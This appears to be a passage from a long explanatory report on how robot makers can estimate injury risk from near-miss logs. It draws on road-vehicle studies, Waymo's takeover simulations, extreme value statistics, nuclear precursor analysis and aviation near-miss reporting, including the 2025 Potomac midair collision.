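| The truck made no attempt to avoid the crash | 1.5% | 43.8% |
| The driver was asleep | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Vehicle failure, among events attributed to the truck | 0% | 4.7% |

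A sleeping driver doesn't brake or swerve, so a recorder triggered by hard braking or swerving rarely detects that the driver is asleep. In one set of truck recordings, near-events were more common when drivers were less tired. A company that used near-events to measure fatigue would have judged drivers to be more tired when they were less tired.

Knipling chose these contrasts because they were stark, and acknowledges that the two groups were similar in many other ways. Like Hale, Knipling accepts comparisons within a narrow category, such as comparing hard braking with collisions into the vehicle ahead. But even that category needs checking, because *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* applied extreme value statistics to the 100-Car data and found a severe discrepancy in near-crashes where a car almost struck the one in front.

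### Newer tests

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking, detected through Google's Android Auto, with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many stretches of road as crashes did. Stretches with more hard braking also had more crashes, after allowing for road type, number of lanes and similar features. At one Californian motorway junction, where two streams of traffic cross within 100 metres, drivers braked hard more than 70 times as often as on the state's average motorway, and there were over 80 crashes in ten years.

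The relationship was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the model uses natural logarithms, twice as much hard braking goes with 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1% more in California. A robot builder who measured the relationship between near-misses and accidents in one set of homes could therefore be badly wrong about another. The braking data were recent while the crash data went back years, so the study mainly captures lasting features such as road layout.

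*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, 2026) describes a test in which people rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from a larger naturalistic study. It concludes that near-crashes are useful for studying events of moderate and high severity, but that their value for studying extreme crashes needs more research. Robot builders most need substitute data for extreme events.

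*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that measures such as time-to-collision are reliable for ranking events by severity but not for calculating absolute risk, because many events with a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds end safely. It also argues that people can use a correlation to set priorities but need to know the cause to design a remedy.

### Sorting the kitchen arm's events

No comparable study of near-misses and injuries exists for household robots, so a builder has to judge from the mechanism of each type of logged event whether it shares a cause with an injury. A useful test is whether a single repair would prevent both.

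| Logged event | Possible injury | Repair that would prevent both |
|---|---|---|
| A knife passes 2 cm from a wrist | Cut | Faster tracking of hands |
| A fork slips out of the gripper | A knife falls on someone's foot | Firmer grip |
| The arm pushes too hard on a jammed drawer | The drawer crushes a finger | Gentler closing movement |
| A passer-by triggers a protective stop | Collision | None, because a collision would require the stop to fail |
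| The supervisor moves a misplaced fork | None | None |
| The arm stalls in front of the drawer | None, unless it is holding something dangerous | Usually none |

Near-misses that look the same in the log can have different causes. If a robot's knife came close to someone because the camera was slow, faster tracking is the right fix. If a joint overshot its target, faster tracking won't help, and the builder needs to look for other overshoots, including those that happened when nobody was nearby.

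The builder should then count events separately for each mechanism, because a large total would hide a mechanism with no recorded events. Reviewers judged 70 of the arm's 900 takeovers to be dangerous. If 50 of these were close passes with a blade and 20 were dropped objects, the log contains useful evidence about cuts and falling objects but none about scalds.

### Harms that give no warning

According to Yorio and Moore, the safety writer Fred Manuele argued that deaths and severe injuries often happen without any forewarning from lesser events. Several household dangers fit this description:

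- **A slow gas leak.** The arm brushes a knob on the cooker and turns it slightly without lighting the flame. The contact is too gentle to exceed a force limit, and the person sees nothing worth stopping.
- **A sudden actuator fault.** An electronic component in a motor fails and drives a joint at full power. The arm may have worked perfectly until that moment, so training on its past behaviour would not help.
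- **Contamination.** The arm puts away a knife that still has raw chicken on it. Someone falls ill two days later, and nobody connects the illness with the arm.

The right sensor would reveal precursor events for some of these harms. A gas detector can sound an alarm long before the concentration is dangerous, and a worn gearbox may draw more current for weeks before it breaks. If a component fails instantly, without such a sign, the builder has to limit the damage in advance, for example with a motor too weak to break a bone and a brake that closes when the power is cut.

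Injuries that happen without warning limit how much a builder can reduce injuries by learning from near-misses. Suppose that 70 out of 100 injuries have the same causes as events in the log, and the other 30 happen without warning. If the builder removes 90% of the shared causes, near-misses fall by 90%, but injuries fall only from 100 to 37, and 30 of those 37 come from hazards that the log has never recorded. As the builder gets better at learning from near-misses, the remaining near-misses become less useful for understanding the remaining injuries.

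### Learning from hospital records

Hospitals have recorded many injuries that don't appear in robots' logs. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues used such records to build ASIMOV-2.0, a set of safety tests, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). They argue that waiting for reports of accidents caused by robots would produce little data, and that people would suffer great harm in the meantime.

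Jindal and colleagues drew on an American system that collects about 500,000 injury reports a year from the emergency departments of roughly 100 hospitals. In one report, a three-year-old had put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. An AI model turns each report into a short scenario and proposes an action, such as telling the grandmother. A second model can check the quality, and five people then answer questions about the likely injury, its severity and the effect of the action. The researchers discarded cases on which the five disagreed too much, which left 319 written scenarios. They made another 287 into short generated videos.

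The leading models of September 2025 chose the right type of injury in an average of 92.3% of the written scenarios. They were worse at judging whether an action would raise or lower the risk, where the best scored 74%. Videos were also harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury was off by 0.75 seconds on average, enough time for the kitchen arm to move more than 37 cm. Newer models may do better, but recognizing a hazard, such as a pill that could poison a child, is clearly easier than judging when to act.

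Injury records can't show how often each danger will occur with a robot. Jindal and colleagues rebalanced the types of injury so that rare ones were better represented. Even the original proportions describe accidents among people, and the proportions are different for machines. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that driverless cars have a different mix of crash types from human drivers. It cites an earlier study of 56.7 million miles by Waymo's driverless cars, in which the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

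A builder can still use the records to look for types of injury that the log would miss. For each type, the builder asks which logged signal would have changed beforehand. Before a cut, the log would probably show the blade close to a hand. The kitchen log has no signal for gas poisoning, or for a child swallowing a pill that the arm left within reach, so the builder needs to add a sensor or a rule. The records are least useful for injuries that only a robot can cause, such as a finger caught between two links of the arm. An engineer has to examine the machine itself to find those.

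## Estimating harm from events that were stopped in time

Sorting the log by mechanism shows which near-misses are evidence about which injuries, but not how many injuries to expect. For that, the builder needs two numbers for each type of event, its rate and the chance that it ends in harm:

expected injuries per hour = sum over event types of (events per hour × chance of injury per event)

If the kitchen arm moves a knife toward someone's wrist once every ten hours, and one such event in 100 ends in a cut, it will cut someone once every 1,000 hours on average. The log records how often these events happen, but the chance of injury is harder to observe, because when a supervisor pulls the knife away, no one sees whether it would have cut the person.

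### Why counting more events doesn't help

In 500 hours, the kitchen arm exceeded its force limit 60 times and injured nobody. By the 3/n rule, the chance of injury per event is at most about 3/60, or 5%. The arm exceeded the limit 60/500 = 0.12 times an hour, so the upper bound on the injury rate is about 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.006 per hour, or one injury every 167 hours.

The builder could have got the same answer without looking at the events, because the arm ran for 500 hours without an injury and 3/500 is also 0.006. The number of exceeded force limits doesn't affect the result, since it cancels out in (60/500) × (3/60) = 3/500.

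Using more types of event makes the estimate worse. The 900 takeovers and the 240 protective stops each give a limit of 0.006 as well, and adding the three limits gives 0.018. All these figures are for an arm with a supervisor beside it, so they set no limit on the harm it would do alone.

To improve the estimate, the builder has to add knowledge about severity. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain how ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, does this. It splits the chance of harm into the chance that someone is exposed, the chance that nobody can control the situation, and the chance that the result is severe. Here is the same split for the force limit, with invented figures:

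- The arm exceeds the limit 0.12 times an hour.
- A hand is in the way 2% of the time.
- The person can't pull the hand out in time in half of those cases.
- The force causes an injury in 10% of the remaining cases.

The product is 0.00012 injuries per hour, or one in about 8,300 hours, which is 50 times lower than the limit from counting. Each figure can come from a different source, such as video, tests with volunteers or injury research. But the uncertainties add up, so if all four figures are upper limits with 95% confidence, the confidence in the product may be only 80%. The figures can depend on the robot, since a faster arm leaves people less time to pull away.

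### Replaying a takeover without the human

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses simulation to estimate what its cars would have done if nobody had taken over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, applied this to 6.1 million miles that the cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. They also included 65,000 miles without an operator. The replay works as follows:

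1. The simulation starts from the car's recorded position and motion at the moment of the takeover. It feeds the recorded sensor data to the driving software the car was using that day and calculates where the car would have gone.
2. The analysts check whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If so, they replace that road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have responded. After a response time, the modelled person brakes or swerves within human limits.
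4. If the two still touch, the analysts estimate the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

Step 3 is necessary because other people reacted to what the operator did. Suppose the software starts to slow down for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and keeps going, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In a replay where the software slows the car down, the vehicle behind follows its recorded path and hits the car, although a real driver would probably have braked.

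Waymo calibrated its response models on recordings of human collisions and near-collisions, with different models for truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Each model gave a single fixed response to a given situation. The results were:

| Severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Injury possible, no airbag inflates | 1 | 8 |
| Injury possible, an airbag inflates | 3 | 5 |
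| Total | 18 | 29 |

Fewer than 0.1% of takeovers led to contact in simulation, but those few account for most of the contacts in the table, including five of the eight severe enough to inflate an airbag. Counting only real collisions would have made the cars look considerably safer than they were without an operator. Schwall and colleagues note that even 6.1 million miles is too little driving to estimate how often more serious crashes would happen.

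### When the model of the other person is wrong

The simulated contacts depend on assumptions about how people would behave. In one replay, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane at night. The analysts assumed from the circumstances that its driver was badly impaired or tired and would not swerve. The simulation therefore ended in a head-on collision at 29 mph, which an alert driver might have avoided.

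The procedure can also miss collisions. The analysts used the response model only if the recorded paths overlapped, so it could remove simulated contacts but not add them. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some events with no simulated contact might have ended in a collision without the takeover, for example if the other driver had been distracted. They suggest giving each replay a probability of contact that reflects the range of human reactions.

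The assumed reaction time could make a large difference to the harm estimate for the kitchen arm. Of its 900 takeovers, 50 involved a blade passing close to someone. Suppose that in every replay of those 50, the knife would have reached the person's wrist 0.9 seconds after the takeover. If the modelled person always pulls away after 0.7 seconds, the replays contain no cuts. If one person in five takes longer than 0.9 seconds to pull away, the replays contain ten cuts, or one every 50 hours.

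A short replay needs fewer assumptions. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026), which studies simulated driving video, leaves other road users' movements unchanged, but only for roughly the first second after the car's action changes, when they have had little time to respond. Longer replays need simulated road users who react. *DRARL* (2025), which uses replayed takeovers to train a driving policy, warns that a policy trained among road users who can't react may fit one recorded situation too closely and become more dangerous.

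Newer simulators learn these reactions from data. *ReactDrive* (2026) describes one that generates video of how the surrounding traffic would respond to a different manoeuvre. Nobody can record a response to something the car didn't do, so the researchers asked people to judge the videos. The judges preferred this simulator's reactions to those of rival systems in 96.0% of comparisons, which shows that the reactions look plausible but not that they are right.

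Waymo (2022) reported testing new software in thousands of simulated scenarios within hours and comparing it with a model of an attentive human driver. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) describes Waymo's newer AI-generated simulations. In the article, Philip Koopman says that even the best simulators can't cover every random hazard, and Missy Cummings objects to using simulated data both to build such a simulator and to validate it.

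Real driving can now provide some of the missing evidence. By June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. But Waymo drove those miles after removing the operators, and a builder needs an estimate before removing them. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) argues that neither simulation nor driving is sufficient alone. Waymo uses a test track to check, for example, that a simulated car brakes as hard as a real one. The builder of the kitchen arm could check a simulation in the same way, using a dummy blade.

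### Extrapolating from close passes to contact

Another method uses the margins in the log, without simulation, to estimate how often a close pass would become a contact. If many passes come within 10 cm, fewer within 5 cm and very few within 2 cm, the builder can extend the pattern to 0 cm, the point of contact. *Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with such extrapolations.

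1. For each pass, find the smallest gap between the blade and the person.
2. Choose a threshold u, such as 10 cm, and keep only the passes with a smaller gap.
3. For each of these, calculate how far the gap fell below the threshold, y = u − gap. Contact means y = u.
4. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the values of y. This is a standard curve for the extreme end of a set of data.

The curve has two parameters. The scale σ describes how widely the values spread, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the extreme values die out. The fitted curve then gives

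chance of contact per close pass = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Suppose 200 passes in 500 hours come within 10 cm, and the best fit is σ = 3 cm and ξ = −0.2. The chance of contact on each of these passes is (1 − 0.2 × 10/3)⁵ = (1/3)⁵, or 0.41%. Multiplying by 200 gives 0.82 expected contacts in 500 hours, or one every 610 hours. This estimate is more informative than the limit of one every 167 hours because it uses how close each pass came. Not every contact causes an injury, so the builder still needs to know how often touching the blade causes a cut.

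The result is sensitive to small changes in the curve. Even with 200 passes, a builder could not confidently rule out any of these three:

| σ | ξ | Expected contacts in 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 cm | −0.3 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 cm | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| 2.6 cm | −0.1 | 1.6 |

With only 20 passes, the uncertainty would be about three times as large, and a curve with σ = 3.75 cm and ξ = −0.4 would also be plausible. When ξ is negative, the curve ends σ/|ξ| beyond the threshold, which is 9.4 cm here. Contact is at 10 cm, so the estimate would be zero contacts.

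Interventions cause a further error. If the supervisor always grabs the arm before the blade is within 3 cm, the log contains no smaller gaps, and the fitted curve may also end at 3 cm. The curve would then reflect the supervisor's vigilance as much as the arm's behaviour. One solution is to simulate each takeover without the intervention and use the resulting gap, though this adds the simulation's errors. As with counts of near-misses, each mechanism needs its own curve.

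### Comparing the predictions with crash counts

Traffic researchers can test this method because the police record crashes. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) applied it to time-to-collision at five intersections in Leeds. They used a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic to simulate an hour of driving at each intersection five times. They then predicted the number of crashes per year and compared it with police reports from 2021 to 2023. The table shows four of the five intersections.

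| Intersection | Recorded crashes per year (95% interval) | Predicted, one curve per simulated hour | Predicted, one curve for all five hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 (0.21–2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 |
| c | 0.67 (0.08–2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| d | 2.67 (1.15–5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 |
| e | 0.33 (0.01–1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 |

Averaging the predictions from separate curves gave results within the intervals for all five intersections, while a single curve fitted to the same simulated traffic did so for three. At intersection b, the two predictions differ by a factor of almost 200. At intersection c, where police had recorded two crashes in three years, the single curve predicted none because it ended 1.27 seconds beyond its threshold and a collision was 1.5 seconds beyond it.

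Even the five successes are weak evidence, because the intervals are wide. A guess of 1.2 crashes a year everywhere would also have fallen inside all five, although choosing that number requires knowing the answers. The published formula also differs from the calculation in the kitchen example, because it scales the chance of contact by the observation time without multiplying by the number of close approaches. This difference makes the agreement harder to interpret.

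Liu and colleagues also counted the crashes in their simulation directly and got 47,304 a year at intersection d and none at b or e. A simulator can thus produce realistic near-misses but unrealistic collisions, so collisions that occur when takeovers are replayed in simulation may be unrealistic too.

Some support comes from real driving. Betschinske and colleagues describe work by Åsljung and colleagues, whose extrapolations from recorded driving agreed with traffic statistics and needed far less driving than counting crashes would. The results depended heavily on the measure of closeness. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews more recent uses, including one that estimated crash risk from the sensor data of automated vehicles on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

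### Calculating what the remaining safeguards would have done

Some disasters are so rare that extrapolation from close calls is hopeless. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead calculates how likely a reported event was to damage a reactor's core, given the safeguards that still worked. It set up this programme after an expert committee recommended such analyses in 1978 and the Three Mile Island reactor suffered core damage in 1979. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure, which in simplified form is:

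1. Screen the plants' event reports and discard those with little bearing on core damage.
2. Take the plant's risk model, which lists the combinations of failures that would damage the core and gives each failure a probability.
3. Set everything that actually went wrong to "failed", and leave the other safeguards at their usual probability of failing.
4. Calculate the chance of core damage, allowing for repairs and other ways the crew could have restored a lost function.
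5. Have a second analyst check the work, and send any precursor to the plant's operator for comment.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually counts an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million, and it reports any event at or above one in 1,000 to Congress. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors from 2024. In one of them, the South Texas 1 reactor lost its outside power supply in July. The reactor shut down automatically, the emergency generators and pumps started, and the analysts put the chance of core damage at four in a million. Catawba 2 also lost outside power in 1996, but a breaker failed to close and left part of the emergency supply without power for almost two and a half hours. The chance of core damage there was 500 times higher, at two in 1,000.

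The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission identified 74 accident precursors between 2015 and 2024. A simple count would treat them all alike, even though two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

Suppose the kitchen arm has two safeguards against cuts. A distance sensor halts the arm, and a separate sensor at the wrist makes the gripper pull back. Each fails one time in 100. If the arm moves a knife toward someone 50 times in 500 hours, and the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together once in 10,000 events, or once in 100,000 hours. The supervisor doesn't count as a safeguard if the arm will work unsupervised.

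The method also covers faults that nobody noticed at the time. If a weekly test shows the distance sensor is dead, the builder should assume it may have been dead since the last successful test. In 40 hours of operation, the arm would have headed for somebody about four times with only the wrist sensor working. The chance of at least one cut in that period would have been about 4%, even though the log may contain no near-misses.

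### Safeguards that fail together

The figure of one cut in 100,000 hours depends on the two sensors failing independently. If a shared power supply causes a tenth of each sensor's failures, it disables both sensors once in 1,000 events. The arm then cuts someone about once in 9,300 hours, nearly 11 times as often. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal that they can fail together.

Krcal, Wang and Backstrom note that analysts typically assign each failure in a nuclear risk model a probability that doesn't depend on the other failures. They name three situations where this may not be realistic enough: several actions by the same operators, events such as earthquakes that damage many things at once, and failures with a common cause. All three have equivalents in a kitchen. For example, a person too distracted to notice the knife is also likely to be slow to pull away.

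Safeguards can also be out of action at the same time by chance. In an example from the NRC, an emergency generator fails its monthly test and may have been unusable for the whole month, including five days when the other generator was out for maintenance. NRC analysts look for such overlaps in other reports from the same plant, but they may miss some because plants don't usually have to report the failure of one unit in a system with several. A robot's log should therefore record the condition of every safeguard continuously, not only when something happens.

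The risk model can also be incomplete. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) reports that the models used for events from 1969 to 1981 were acknowledged to be inadequate. Most of the NRC's current models leave out fires or floods inside the plant, so its analysts assess these separately. Nobody has decades of failure records for household robots, so their builders will often have to guess the probabilities.

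### What a reviewer should ask to see

- **The conditions the estimate applies to.** It should state whether a supervisor was present and which version of the software was running. Waymo's trained operators were also more attentive than ordinary drivers, so a professional tester's record is a poor guide to what a family would catch.
- **The number of events behind each probability, and the confidence level.** With 500 hours and no injuries, the upper limit is 0.006 per hour at 95% confidence but 0.0022 at 67%, the level in ISO 21448's example.
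- **A test length fixed in advance.** Betschinske and colleagues warn that extending a failed test gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck.
- **Replays of moments when nobody intervened.** The real outcome is known for these, so the reviewer can compare it with the simulated one. The builder should also show how the results change if people react more slowly or not at all.
- **A prediction of something that did happen.** A curve fitted to half of the hours should predict how many passes came within 3 cm in the other half. The reviewer should also see the estimate for several thresholds.
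- **Test records for every safeguard,** with a list of the power supplies, sensors and computers they share and the periods when more than one was out of action.
- **The hazards left out of the total,** such as gas leaks, for which the kitchen log has no signal.

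## What robot makers can take from near-miss reporting in aviation

An estimate of harm can help prevent it only if the estimate reaches someone who can change the robot. For 50 years, US aviation has passed reports of near-misses to people who can act on them. The system has led to many repairs, but it failed before a collision in January 2025 that killed 67 people, even though records of close encounters at the same airport had accumulated for years.

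### Reports from the people involved

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport and hit a mountaintop. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

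The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, paid for a national reporting system and asked the space agency NASA to run it, because NASA doesn't punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976 and has since received more than 2.3 million reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of these, other civilian pilots 1,418 and flight attendants 1,302. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers sent fewer than 300 each.

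NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the staff handle a report:

1. The reporter describes the event on a form. A strip at the top holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days and group it with any others about the same event.
3. If something is unclear, an analyst may telephone the reporter.
4. The staff send the strip back as a dated receipt and remove everything else that could identify someone.
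5. They code the most useful reports for a public database and destroy the originals.

The analysts are pilots and retired controllers and mechanics. NASA doesn't let them hold a continuing job with the FAA or an airline.

The receipt can protect a reporter who broke a rule. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says the agency will not fine such a person or suspend their licence if the violation was unintentional and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence. The person must also have reported the event to NASA within ten days, and the FAA must not have found them in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation and investigate what it learns from other sources.

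NASA's reporting scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. If someone reports one, NASA forwards the report to the authorities with the reporter's name attached, so nobody can use a report to escape the consequences of a crash.

When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. It has sent more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. After an alert in 2023 about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed a holding pattern in different directions and set a date for correcting them. NASA can't order a repair, so the recipient decides whether to act. These cases show that reports lead to changes, but NASA says the number of accidents prevented is unknowable.

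### Company programmes and flight recorders

Many airlines and repair stations also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report to their own company. FAA's *N 8900.765* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, non-punitive program meant to lead to corrective action. A committee decides whether each report qualifies. FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information* states that the law has presumed since 2018 that reports qualify.

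One such programme, for business aviation, received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in 2025. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the Air Charter Safety Foundation describes the fall from earlier years as encouraging, but plans to check that people haven't simply tired of reporting. Its *ACSF ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) is more cautious, describing the reports as good for finding where risk is concentrated but not precise enough to measure how much the risk has changed.

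Flight-data monitoring doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, because the aircraft records its speed, height and other measurements, and software on the ground checks them for values outside the airline's limits. According to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*, a 2026 document, 57 operators have an approved programme and four are awaiting approval. Operators must review the trends with the FAA every quarter, and each programme needs a structure for devising and tracking corrections. If a problem returns after a correction, the airline has to look for the cause again.

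Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a joint programme of the FAA and the industry, has combined these sources since 2007, and more than 220 operators have joined. According to ASIAS, the first safety measures based entirely on its data, with no accident or incident behind them, came in 2014. In 2022 its analysis led Denver's airport to adopt a three-degree approach path so that aircraft heading for two neighbouring runways would trigger fewer collision warnings. That change ended a decade-long effort.

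### The collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter flying south along the Potomac River collided with a regional jet descending towards runway 33 of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. The collision, about 278 feet above the river, killed all 64 people on the jet and all three in the helicopter. The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB's) *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001. The NTSB investigates accidents but doesn't regulate anyone.

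Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport handled 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings. Over that period, the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions on which an airliner and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically, about one for every 62 take-offs and landings. CBS News reported that in 85 of them, the two aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

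In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy gave Congress the board's full analysis, including counts from other sources. The monthly averages differ greatly.

| What someone could have counted | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet | 2021–2024 | 390 |
| Cockpit warnings ordering a pilot to climb or descend, within 10 nautical miles of the airport | 2023–2025 | 15 |
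| Helicopter on one of two river routes within 500 feet of an airliner | 2018–2025 | 5.6 |
| Airliner and helicopter within 1,500 feet and 200 feet | 2021–2024 | 2.2 |
| Airline pilots' ASAP reports of close calls with helicopters | 2020–2024 | 1.5 |

Not all of the 390 encounters a month were near-collisions, because controllers routinely let a helicopter pass close to an airliner once the helicopter's pilot reported having the airliner in sight. The 85 closest events are harder to dismiss as routine. None of them ended in a collision, but that was weak reassurance, because by the 3/n rule, 39 months without a collision are compatible with a rate of up to one every 13 months.

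### What the FAA and the Army did with their data

Between June 2022 and May 2025, FAA software automatically flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport, and the agency's reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. According to Homendy, the reviewers looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule and didn't normally check for voluntary reports of the same event.

Checking for broken rules can't reveal a danger that the rules permit. A helicopter on this route was allowed to fly as high as 200 feet. At that height over the east bank, it would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to runway 33. Pilots in the Army battalion had assumed that staying at or below the published height kept them clear of airliners.

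Some controllers had understood the problem. After an airliner and a military helicopter nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group at the airport's tower proposed moving the route or closing that part of it. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation for why their superiors didn't adopt it. They also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because "hotspot" is a term for ground movements. The agency was supposed to review the chart every year but couldn't produce any record of doing so.

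The data also didn't reach people who could have used them. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, reviewed its own collision warnings, often months late, and had no access to the FAA's distance measurements. Helicopter operators mostly didn't know they had set off warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

The Army had no flight-data monitoring for its helicopters, so it didn't know that they routinely flew above the permitted height. It took no part in ASIAS and didn't ask the FAA for data. Its pilots could file hazard reports, but nobody in the brigade had filed one in the year before the collision. Until shortly before the collision, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, who could spend only half their time on flight safety.

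Investigators found that Army pilots felt free to raise concerns, so fear of punishment doesn't explain the lack of reports from the Army. The tower's controllers filed about 40 reports a year in their own programme, but the FAA took little action on them.

Better use of the data might not have prevented this collision. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* also blames the controllers' workload, altimeter errors and the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet. But it lists the placement of the route first among the causes, along with the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations. In March 2025 the FAA's acting head conceded that "something was missed" (Sweeney, McMichael and Ali, 2025, *FAA administrator*). By then the FAA had removed that stretch of the route from its charts.

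### How people get used to near-misses

People can read a near-miss as a warning or as proof that the safeguards work. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to judge a manager's decisions on a space mission, varying only the outcome. When luck alone had saved the mission, participants rated the manager about as highly as when nothing had gone wrong, and much higher than when the mission failed.

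In another task, people chose whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through a dust storm or wait. Those who knew the rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to drive. Dillon and Tinsley found that near-misses made the danger feel smaller.

A close pass that injures no one is evidence of safety, but usually weak evidence. Suppose the kitchen arm's knife cuts someone either once in 100 close passes or once in ten, and the two rates seem equally likely. After three passes without a cut, the probability that the lower rate is correct rises only from 50% to 57%. A person who has watched those three passes may feel much safer than this small change justifies.

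The Washington controllers had far more than three reassuring experiences. Homendy says visual separation had worked so often that controllers expected it to work, and that some helicopter pilots may have got into the habit of reporting traffic in sight before they had found it. Automatic alerts did little to counter this. Allendoerfer and colleagues, whose research Homendy cites, estimated that 81% to 87% of controllers' conflict alerts were nuisances. On the night of the collision, the alert sounded about 20 seconds before impact. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, and they said they could.

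Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that people became more complacent when they heard only that a disaster had not happened, and more cautious when they heard how close it had come to happening. A robot should therefore log "blade 2 cm from the wrist, person looking away" rather than "task completed, no contact".

### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

A robot's log is more like a flight recorder than like ASRS. It can include events that a person would be too embarrassed to report, but it records only what the builder chose to measure. A pilot can explain that a chart was confusing, and someone working beside the kitchen arm can similarly report that it always swings round when the kettle boils. Makers therefore need reports from people as well as logs, and they have to protect the people who report. A technician who skipped a brake test, or a parent who left a toddler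 alone with the arm, will keep quiet if reporting it means losing a job or a warranty.

The independence of NASA's reporting system is harder to copy. An airline pilot can report to NASA without telling the airline, while a robot's data normally go straight to the manufacturer, which would have to pay for a recall and may have to defend itself in court with the same records. NASA argues that reporters trust it because it is neither their employer nor their regulator. A separate collector would also solve the problem that led to the TWA crash, since two makers that use the same gripper could learn from each other's near-misses, such as a dropped knife.

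Robot makers would lose more useful information than aviation does if they made near-miss reports fully anonymous. NASA can destroy the original report because the account is still useful without the reporter's name. A robot maker needs the original recording to replay a takeover or retrain a danger model, and that recording may show a family in its kitchen. Blurring faces helps protect privacy, but the recording must still show hand positions accurately. A workable compromise is for an outside body to hold the recordings and lend them for a stated purpose.

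Aviation can generalise from one report because thousands of crews fly the same approach from the same chart. Homes differ, so a near-miss beside one family's cooker may reveal little about another family's. But all the arms that run the same software share its faults, which is not true of pilots. However, the software keeps changing. Suppose a fleet has 20 close passes a month and gets a new version every week, so that each version has about five. A version that doubled the danger would produce ten or more only about half the time, and a version that changed nothing would still produce ten or more about one week in 30.

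Robot makers can act on near-misses faster than aviation can. NASA's analysts read a report, write to an airport and wait for someone to repaint a taxiway, whereas a robot maker could add each day's near-misses to that night's training. But this skips the step in which a person asks what went wrong. If a loose camera caused the near-misses, training may teach the arm to compensate for the camera's error, and the arm will then misjudge distances once someone secures the camera. A person should assign a cause to each event before it enters the training data, and the maker should hold some events back to test the retrained robot.

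### Who collects robot near-misses in late 2026

ASRS accepts reports from drone operators on a separate form and has published a newsletter about them since 2021. Robots on the ground appear to have no equivalent. Most of the reporting rules that cover them apply only after an injury. American employers, for example, must report a worker's death within eight hours and an amputation or hospitalization within 24, whether or not a robot was involved. The OECD's register of AI incidents included the hug in Xi'an, but the register depends on news coverage.

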